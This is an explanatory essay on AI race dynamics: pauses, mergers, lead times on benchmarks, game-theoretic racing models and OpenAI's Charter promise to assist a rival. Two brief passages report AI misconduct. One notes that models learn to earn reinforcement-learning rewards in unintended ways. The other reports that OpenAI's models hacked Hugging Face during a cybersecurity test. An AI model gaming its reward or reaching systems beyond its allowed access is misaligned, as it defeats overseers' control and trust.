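# Would a Leading AI Developer Pause or Join Forces with Its Rivals?

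## What a pause or a merger would mean, and how close the competition is

A small number of companies, usually called frontier developers or frontier laboratories, train AI models that are at or near the highest capability of the day. Several of their leaders believe that the technology could do great harm if people misuse it or lose control of it, but they still compete to build it. A long-standing question in AI governance is what one of these companies would do if it came to believe that its own next model was dangerous.

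Suppose the company is a few weeks from starting to train that model. It can carry on and add safeguards along the way. It can pause or slow down and use the time for safety work. Or it can stop competing with at least one rival by merging with it, sharing a project with it or working on its behalf. How much the company gives up with each option depends on exactly what it stops and how far behind the others are.

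### Where a developer can stop

A pause is a temporary stop to a specified activity. Specifying the activity matters because a model goes through several stages, and a developer can stop at any of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data on a cluster of chips that runs for weeks or months. Postponing it delays the whole next generation of models, but customers notice nothing for a while. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, its current models stayed on sale, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

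Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and rewards it for succeeding. Much of a model's skill at long, independent work comes from this stage, and so does some of its bad behaviour, because a model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. A pause at this stage delays improvements to an existing generation of models. Developers probably rely on RL when they release models in quick succession. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), which is hardly enough time for four new pretraining runs in a row.

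Developers often start using a model internally before the public hears of it. Their staff write code and run experiments with it, so pausing internal use directly slows the company's research, though by how much is uncertain. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated in late 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The commentator thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate concerned a model newer than any Anthropic had released.

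Release comes last, and a developer can hold back all or part of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that his company held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Partial restriction is more common now. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

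People often use "pause" to mean either holding back a finished model or stopping a training run, which causes a lot of confusion. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but its staff can still use the model to build the next one, so the company may lose no ground in research and may even gain some in private. A company that stops a training run gives up capability it would otherwise have had. The two also guard against different dangers. Holding back a release keeps criminals from misusing the model through public access, but it does nothing to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the company's servers, or to stop the model from misbehaving inside the company.

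Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first and that the benefits are large. He still wants the industry to slow down. Pausing and pacing can overlap in practice, since a developer that delays one training run by some weeks has paused the run and slowed its own progress.

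A company can pause unilaterally, whatever its rivals do, or conditionally, only if they also stop or only while it is far enough ahead of them. Amodei's essay has elements of both. He lists steps that Anthropic has taken alone, and he asks for legislation that would bind everyone. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely, a condition that depends on the evidence rather than the competition.

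In the narrow legal sense, a pause is voluntary if no law or order compelled it, even if the company was under considerable pressure to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It emerged only afterwards that OpenAI had for months trained models that could reach a shared message board, as thezvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A company that stops training after a discovery like that could lawfully have continued, but its choice is less free than that of a company with a clean record. Customers who threaten to leave and governments that threaten to regulate narrow the choice further. The most informative cases are therefore pauses with no obvious trigger. Amodei presents Anthropic's delay as one, saying that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one lay behind it, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic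 pushes next AI model to January*.

### Ways of joining a rival

Companies can combine to very different degrees:

- In a full merger, two companies become one, with one set of owners and one board. The rivalry between them ends for good, if the competition authorities allow it.
- In an acquisition, one company buys control of the other. The buyer may fold the laboratory into its own or leave it to run separately.
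- In a hiring deal, a company pays to take another's key staff, and often a licence to its technology, without buying the company itself. What remains of the smaller company carries on, sometimes as a shell. Such deals are quicker than acquisitions and may avoid a merger review.
- In a shared project, the companies stay separate and pool people, chips or results for a stated purpose. The purpose could be as modest as a common safety test or as large as a joint training run.
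- A company can also stop competing and help a rival that is closer to the goal. This is the rarest form, since the helper gives up its own product and may get nothing back.

Only some ways of joining forces would make a race less intense. A merger removes one competitor. A hiring deal usually strengthens one competitor at another's expense, and companies make such deals mostly to go faster. Shared safety work can leave both companies moving as fast as before.

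### The competitors and who controls them

Three companies held the top places in late 2026, with others in the United States and China behind them.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose together with the shareholders' interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google own minority stakes.
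- OpenAI makes the GPT models. Its business is also a public benefit corporation, under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft is a large shareholder.
- Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes.
- Meta and xAI also train large models. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company SpaceX.
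- The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They publish many of their models with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run them.

Directors of a public benefit corporation may legally accept a loss to serve its stated purpose, but the legal form doesn't oblige them to pause in any particular case. The form matters less at Meta and xAI, because one man at each company has enough votes to order or forbid a pause.

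### How long a lead lasts

The best long record of who is ahead comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

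The seven-week figure overstates how close the companies are, because a new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. GPT-5 led for 61 days from August 2025, until OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro beat it by half a point. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored above both, came out 103 days after GPT-5. Those 103 days are the more useful number for a company considering a pause, because they are roughly how long a competitor needed to catch up with a given model. OpenAI also held the top place for 194 days in a row from September 2024, with o1-mini and then o1.

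In other periods the leaders were nearly tied. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top. In its mid-2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released seven weeks later, had 161.0, a difference far inside the margin of error.

Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into time. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when OpenAI released it in September 2026, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. At Epoch's estimated rate, that is a lead of about seven weeks. The lead also depended on the subject, since Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164 on Epoch's software engineering scores.

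Chinese developers are further behind. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Its mid-2026 scores fit that pattern, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, scoring 152.7, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had scored seven months earlier. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI mentions evidence of this for open-weight models in particular. Amodei puts the gap at a few months between the leading American companies and generally six to 12 months between American and Chinese models, according to Mathur's report.

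The ranking changed even faster in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes its own Intelligence Index, recorded three different companies at or near the top within two months. Google had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model then tied with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. Four weeks later Google held first place alone, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that by 17 November Carbon was third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which took third place. The scores were then 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 61 for Neon and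 60 for Carbon.

Fable 5.2's first place in that list depends on its most expensive setting, where it scores 65. One setting down, the top models tie at 62, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, based on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, although it found the model weak at software engineering. All these rankings leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, which matter most for the speed of research.

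### Why weeks matter, and what a lead is worth

At the ECI's recent rate of increase, a delay of six weeks, the minimum that Anthropic announced, amounts to about 1.6 points, nearly the whole gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Six weeks is also about two fifths of the time Google took to pass GPT-5. A company that pauses while its rivals continue can therefore expect to lose much of its lead in six weeks and all of it in six months.

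This arithmetic is rough. A run that starts six weeks late may not delay the release by six weeks, because the developer can keep improving the generation it already has. The loss may also be temporary. Google was well behind for much of 2026 and recovered within weeks, though it has Alphabet's profits to fund it while it is behind. But weeks could matter far more than they do now under recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors with less and less human work. If a better model makes research much faster, a small lead could grow instead of closing.

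Close competition also limits what a merger could achieve. If Anthropic and OpenAI had merged in November 2026, Google would have been one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2. The merged company would have had one fewer serious rival, but it still would not have had time to slow down.

A lead on an index is also different from a commercial lead. Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place while it was available only to selected users. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, against $6.44 for Neon, which scores four points less. Many customers will take the cheaper model. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a given job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard for an employee, not even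 the two at the top of the ECI.

The economist Brad DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, arguing that if the best model's lead over its competitors has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market, and the money will go to whoever builds useful systems on top of the models. The percentages mean little, since the index has no natural zero. But if he is right about the market, a company that paused and temporarily lost first place might lose little revenue, provided it kept selling its current models.

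A company may also want to be first for the sake of safety. Amodei's case for Anthropic is a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts talent and pushes its competitors to copy it. He says this works better when the company is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that thinks this way has both safety and commercial reasons to protect its lead, which a pause would put at risk.

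## Why a developer that fears the risk may still race

A developer that fears its next model can stop only its own work, so what a pause would achieve, and what the developer would lose by it, depends on its rivals. Game theory is the study of choices like this, in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied it to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), years before today's large language models existed, and researchers who model racing often start from their model or criticize it.

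### A race that the fastest team wins

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s, and there is a disaster with probability 1 − s.

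A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds another team winning. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team may have high enmity without hating its rival, because it expects to lose all its business or thinks the rival would use the system badly.

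Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the difference between them Δ, the lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. The follower has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader's system works with probability s, so the follower gets s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own safety just enough to overtake, which gives it almost s − Δ.

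Staying behind is at least as good when s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower would get a payoff of 0.25 by staying behind and nearly 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

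The developers in this model all want to avoid a disaster and judge the odds correctly. Even so, the leader facing an 80% chance of disaster can't reduce that risk. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.3, the follower would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and a disaster would become more likely.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The more the follower minds losing to the leader, the less room the leader has for safety work. A leader that wants more room therefore gains more from being trusted by its nearest rival than from trusting that rival.

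A larger lead increases safety, and so does sharing the prize. If the teams agree in advance to split the profits equally, whoever wins, their only remaining reason to race is distrust of each other's intentions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share very large profits. The payoff formula also shows that enmity lowers the teams' own payoffs. If two teams have equal chances of winning, each can expect a payoff of half the safety level when enmity is 1, and three quarters of it when enmity is 0.5.

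The formal case for merging is that it can both widen the leader's lead and end the rivalry between the teams that merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety equals its lead of 0.2. If the top two merge and the merged team is only as capable as the better of them, its lead and its safety rise to 0.5. Its members also no longer mind which of them wins the race. But if the third team's capability is 0.68, the merger raises safety only from 0.2 to 0.22. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, they would have this problem with Google. A merger between the followers could even reduce safety, if pooling their staff and chips brought them closer to the leader.

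### More teams and better information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. For an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
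|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk if the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n for n teams. Setting the expected gain equal to this added risk gives s = µ/(en). As n grows, each team's carelessness is less likely to matter, so each has less reason to be careful. When everyone's capability is public, extra teams add danger for a different reason, because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader.

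However, more teams can make the race slightly safer if skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In the model, surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Public benchmarks put today's frontier developers nearer to the bottom row of the table, although the companies keep some of their AI systems private. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that teams choose only once, so they can use information to decide how much risk to take but not to detect a rival speeding up and respond.

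### The pause game

In a simpler model without safety levels, each of two developers either pauses or races. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival pauses, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Each developer therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by both pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this structure behind the usual argument for racing to artificial general intelligence, and disputes that argument. It argues that racing has large risks of its own, that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one side's racing makes the other more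 likely to race.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5. A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability p can expect 3p + (1 − p) from pausing and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so pausing is better when p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. It has two stable outcomes. If both developers expect a pause, both pause, and if both expect a race, both race. A developer no longer gains by racing while its rival pauses, but it needs to be fairly confident that the rival will pause before it does so itself.

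A developer moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt when racing alone becomes worth less to it than a joint pause. This can happen because first place earns less, the winner has to share the prize, or customers and courts punish recklessness. It can also happen because the developer comes to take the risk seriously. Suppose that the payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for a joint pause, 2 for a race between both and 1 for pausing alone ignore disaster. Suppose also that any race ends in disaster with probability q, and that disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q), which is less than 3 once q is above 25%. If q is 37.5%, racing alone is worth 2.5. If the rival races, racing is worth 1.25 and pausing 0.625. The developer then needs less confidence that its rival will pause before pausing becomes its better choice, and the threshold falls to 56%.

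But if the developer is sure that its rival will race, racing is better than pausing unless disaster is certain, because 2(1 − q) is more than 1 − q for any q below 1. The rival's work would cause the disaster anyway. This is probably the most important reason a frightened developer might race, and it depends on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 30% with one developer racing and 70% with both. Racing alone is then worth 2.8, pausing while the rival races is worth 0.7, and joining the race is worth 0.6, so pausing is better whatever the rival does.

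So people who disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma may really be disagreeing about these probabilities. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers set their own.

Company leaders' public statements don't settle which game they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit a stag hunt, but a developer in the prisoner's dilemma could honestly give them too, since it also prefers a joint pause (worth 3) to a joint race (worth 2). The games differ in whether a developer would still pause once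 the others had stopped, and neither man was asked about that.

### What favours cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what makes companies more likely to cooperate in games like these. All three were at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, on the understanding that others will do the same. The companies can go on competing in everything else. A pause is a more extreme case, but the same reasoning applies to it. They identify five factors:

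- High trust: each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate. In the pause game this is p.
- Shared upside: cooperating together is worth a lot.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much by it.
- Low advantage: a company that exploits the other's restraint doesn't gain much.
- Shared downside: a race between both is bad for both.

In the pause game, these factors can substitute for one another, so companies that don't much trust each other can still cooperate if the payoffs are favourable enough. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for pausing together from 3 to 3.5 lowers the trust that a pause requires from two thirds to one half. Any one of three other changes would have the same effect: raising the payoff for pausing alone from 1 to 1.5, lowering the payoff for racing alone from 2.5 to 2, or lowering the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1.5.

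Several features of the real competition make cooperation harder. When the leading companies are close together, each gains more by exploiting another's restraint. A company that underrates the danger sees less reason not to race, and its more cautious rivals know this and trust it less. Trust and distrust can each reinforce themselves, so Askell and colleagues think some forgiveness is useful, since without it a misunderstanding could set off a spiral of suspicion. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that expects to meet its rival again has a reputation to protect and can retaliate later.

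They also argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. An industry can create some of this pressure itself. For example, the American nuclear industry has a body that inspects its plants and spreads good practice. That body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it with real penalties.

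### When developers can watch and respond

The most important change in the models of 2026 is that some let developers adjust as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further past the threshold.

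Profits grow at a rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, averaged in a particular way over a race that starts at the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and a lasting joint slowdown isn't. The firms aren't caught in a trap here, since both earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety.
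- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the stag hunt.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a strategy of always racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are at hazards of 0.5 and 1. If safety research nearly keeps up with the fastest possible development, at g = 0.9, the lines drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by waiting for it. In the middle range, though, a firm can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to stop a profit-maximising firm from trying.

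Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm whose progress stays hidden until deployment can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range (provided the hazard can never rise too high), pacing then survives only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. This is close to the opposite of the 2013 result, because here the firms can retaliate. A developer is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close, but it has a reason not to if it knows the rival will notice. Which effect is stronger in practice probably depends on what developers can see, and how quickly. Outside verification of a pause would provide the more useful kind of information, since it shows what a rival is doing without necessarily showing how good its models are.

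*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, assumes that stopping is permanent and finds that transparency can also backfire. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would be too risky even for a firm whose rival stood still. If detection is very slow, it can be stable for neither firm ever to stop, which makes disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival will never stop. With little trust, the firms race to disaster, and with moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because a firm that would soon see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

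In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how strong the pressure to race is. In the model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during a period when AI does more and more of the research. In the main scenario, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three and maximised their joint value would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

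Under the common rule, an extra month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets what is lost by waiting. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points before it will delay. Half a point of the difference arises because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 points come from its fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

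If one laboratory alone slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone, so a unilateral pause looks weak by this measure, but it is far from useless.

Gan's figures also support the older result on the number of teams. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. By these figures, a merger that reduced three competitors to two would do slightly more good than one laboratory going almost silent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more cautious about mergers. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed, but consolidation improves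 welfare only in some environments. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value.

Gan's percentages depend on chosen assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race as fast as the example assumes. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The ideal pace is also hard to take literally, since it would put 0.06% of computing power into research and nearly halt the industry for years. If the rule can delay the industry by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 47%. That is still a large reduction for a year's delay, if the assumptions about how quickly safety research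 progresses are right.

### How well the assumptions fit

In the 2013 model the race ends when somebody wins, but the actual race has had no finish so far. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead rather than reach an end point. They note that companies entering a market later often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. The results change a lot when coming first matters less. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest is half as decisive, the laboratories spend 8% of their computing power on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Recursive self-improvement could still end the race if it made a small lead permanent.

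The case for racing is also weaker when nobody knows which line of research will work, because winning then depends more on luck. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one ahead of the other, and includes a term for technological uncertainty. If the countries are equal and only one of them races, the paper's formula gives that country a 73% chance of winning when uncertainty is low (0.15), but only 52% when it is ten times higher.

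The 2013 model also assumes that a given amount of safety always slows development by the same amount. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that money spent on safety speeds up development less than money spent on other things. Some safety work may earn back its cost, because customers want reliable models. Even where it doesn't, the amount by which safety slows development can change during the race. In Gan's model, when every laboratory is forced to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the laboratories respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same share devoted to safety, it would be 4%. So a developer that makes its models safer may give up some of the added safety to go faster, an effect that no model with a fixed trade-off can capture.

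Most of these models also take the progress of safety research as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations, along with the assumption of two identical players. The assumption about safety research matters particularly for pauses. Any delay helps if safety knowledge grows with time alone, but if it grows mainly through work on the newest models, pausing their development may also slow the research that was supposed to justify the pause.

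The assumption I'd trust least — that a company has one set of preferences —

 is also the one that every model here shares. A chief executive, a safety researcher and an investor at the same company may put different numbers in the pause game's table. Enmity isn't uniform either, since a company may mind losing to one rival much less than to another. Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven only by profit in order to study a bad case, and say that they don't find it plausible, because people who care about the consequences run these companies and work in them. They add a warning that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

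People also behave differently from the players in the equations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less often when they were ahead. Their first choices predicted their later ones, while their general attitude to risk mattered less. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are weak evidence about companies. They do fit the 2013 model's claim that a lead makes a developer more careful, and they suggest that a developer's early choices could have lasting effects.

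## OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and the 2023 approach to Anthropic

In 2018, when OpenAI was still a non-profit research laboratory with little to sell, it published a short statement of principles called its Charter. OpenAI promised in it that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

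OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else to build safe AGI. No other frontier developer appears to have published a similar promise. OpenAI's directors discussed joining a rival in November 2023, but in very different circumstances from those the Charter describes.

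### When the promise would apply

OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned". The best guide to its meaning is probably the commitments in OpenAI's Charter, which include using AGI for the benefit of all and not helping anyone concentrate power unduly. A company about to build AGI ahead of everyone else would have trouble showing that it wasn't concentrating power, whatever its intentions.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, gave sworn testimony in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which covers part of that testimony, he expected the person in charge of AGI to be someone skilled in the use of power, and compared the choice to one between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for anyone like a saint to gain that position. If he is right, a strict reading of "value-aligned" might rule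 out every plausible rival.

"Safety-conscious" is easier to check, because outsiders can look at a developer's safety framework, its test results and how many people it employs on safety. But it's unclear how careful the rival has to be. If it only has to take safety seriously, most frontier developers would say they qualify. But if it has to be at least as careful as OpenAI, OpenAI would have to admit that a competitor met that standard, which it has a commercial reason to avoid.

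The rival must also come close to AGI before OpenAI does. Outsiders can't easily tell who will get there first, because the leading companies are close together and keep some of their models private. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help might have to prove its lead by showing OpenAI its most valuable secrets.

OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so this isn't a fixed threshold. It didn't say whether "success" meant building AGI at all or building it first. If it means building AGI at all, and three companies each have an independent 30% chance of doing so within two years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but none of the three meets the condition. In practice their chances would rise together, since they use similar methods and learn from each other. All three might then pass 50% at about the same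 time, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to stand aside just when it could plausibly win. If "success" means being first, three evenly matched companies could never meet the condition, however close AGI was.

OpenAI would judge all of this, presumably through its board. The Charter has no outside arbiter, and the company left the details to "case-by-case agreements", which the rival would also have to accept. OpenAI did agree to let outsiders judge a related question when money depended on it. Under its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

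### What assistance would involve

OpenAI has never published a plan for assisting anyone. It could offer at least staff, computing power and model weights, and each would be difficult in a different way.

OpenAI's staff would probably be the most useful help it could give a rival, since they know which experiments failed and how to run very large training jobs. But a company can't order its employees to work for somebody else. They could resign, start a new laboratory or join a third competitor. Those who owned shares in OpenAI might also lose a lot of money if it stopped competing.

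Computing power is easier to transfer in principle, but OpenAI rents much of its capacity from other companies and would need their consent or new contracts before a rival could use it.

OpenAI could quickly give a rival a copy of its model weights, but could never take them back. The weights would also be less useful than they sound, because engineers can't simply merge them into a model with a different design. The rival could still use OpenAI's model to write code, produce training data, or check its own model's work. Sharing the weights would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

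The promise to "stop competing" is just as unclear. It could require OpenAI only to stop training new models, or also to stop selling its existing ones. Under a narrow version, OpenAI would end its largest training runs and lend its safety researchers to the leader, but keep selling its products. This would cost OpenAI much less than closing the business and might achieve most of the Charter's purpose.

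### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. It has been at or near the front of the field for much of the time since 2018, so it could say that no other project had come close to AGI before it did. It could say this even when a rival leads the rankings, because a better benchmark score doesn't show that the rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

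OpenAI would also have to give up far more to act on the promise now than in 2018, when it would have given up a research programme. By May 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company were all planning to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) expected the offerings to be among the largest ever. Investors in such a company would want to know when it might stop competing.

For some years OpenAI cited the promise as a real constraint. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company's structure gave it good incentives.

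*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It doesn't mention the Charter or repeat its promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable reading of the company's direction, but OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in late June 2026. By then OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by the five new principles, so the promise no longer seems to be part of how the company explains itself.

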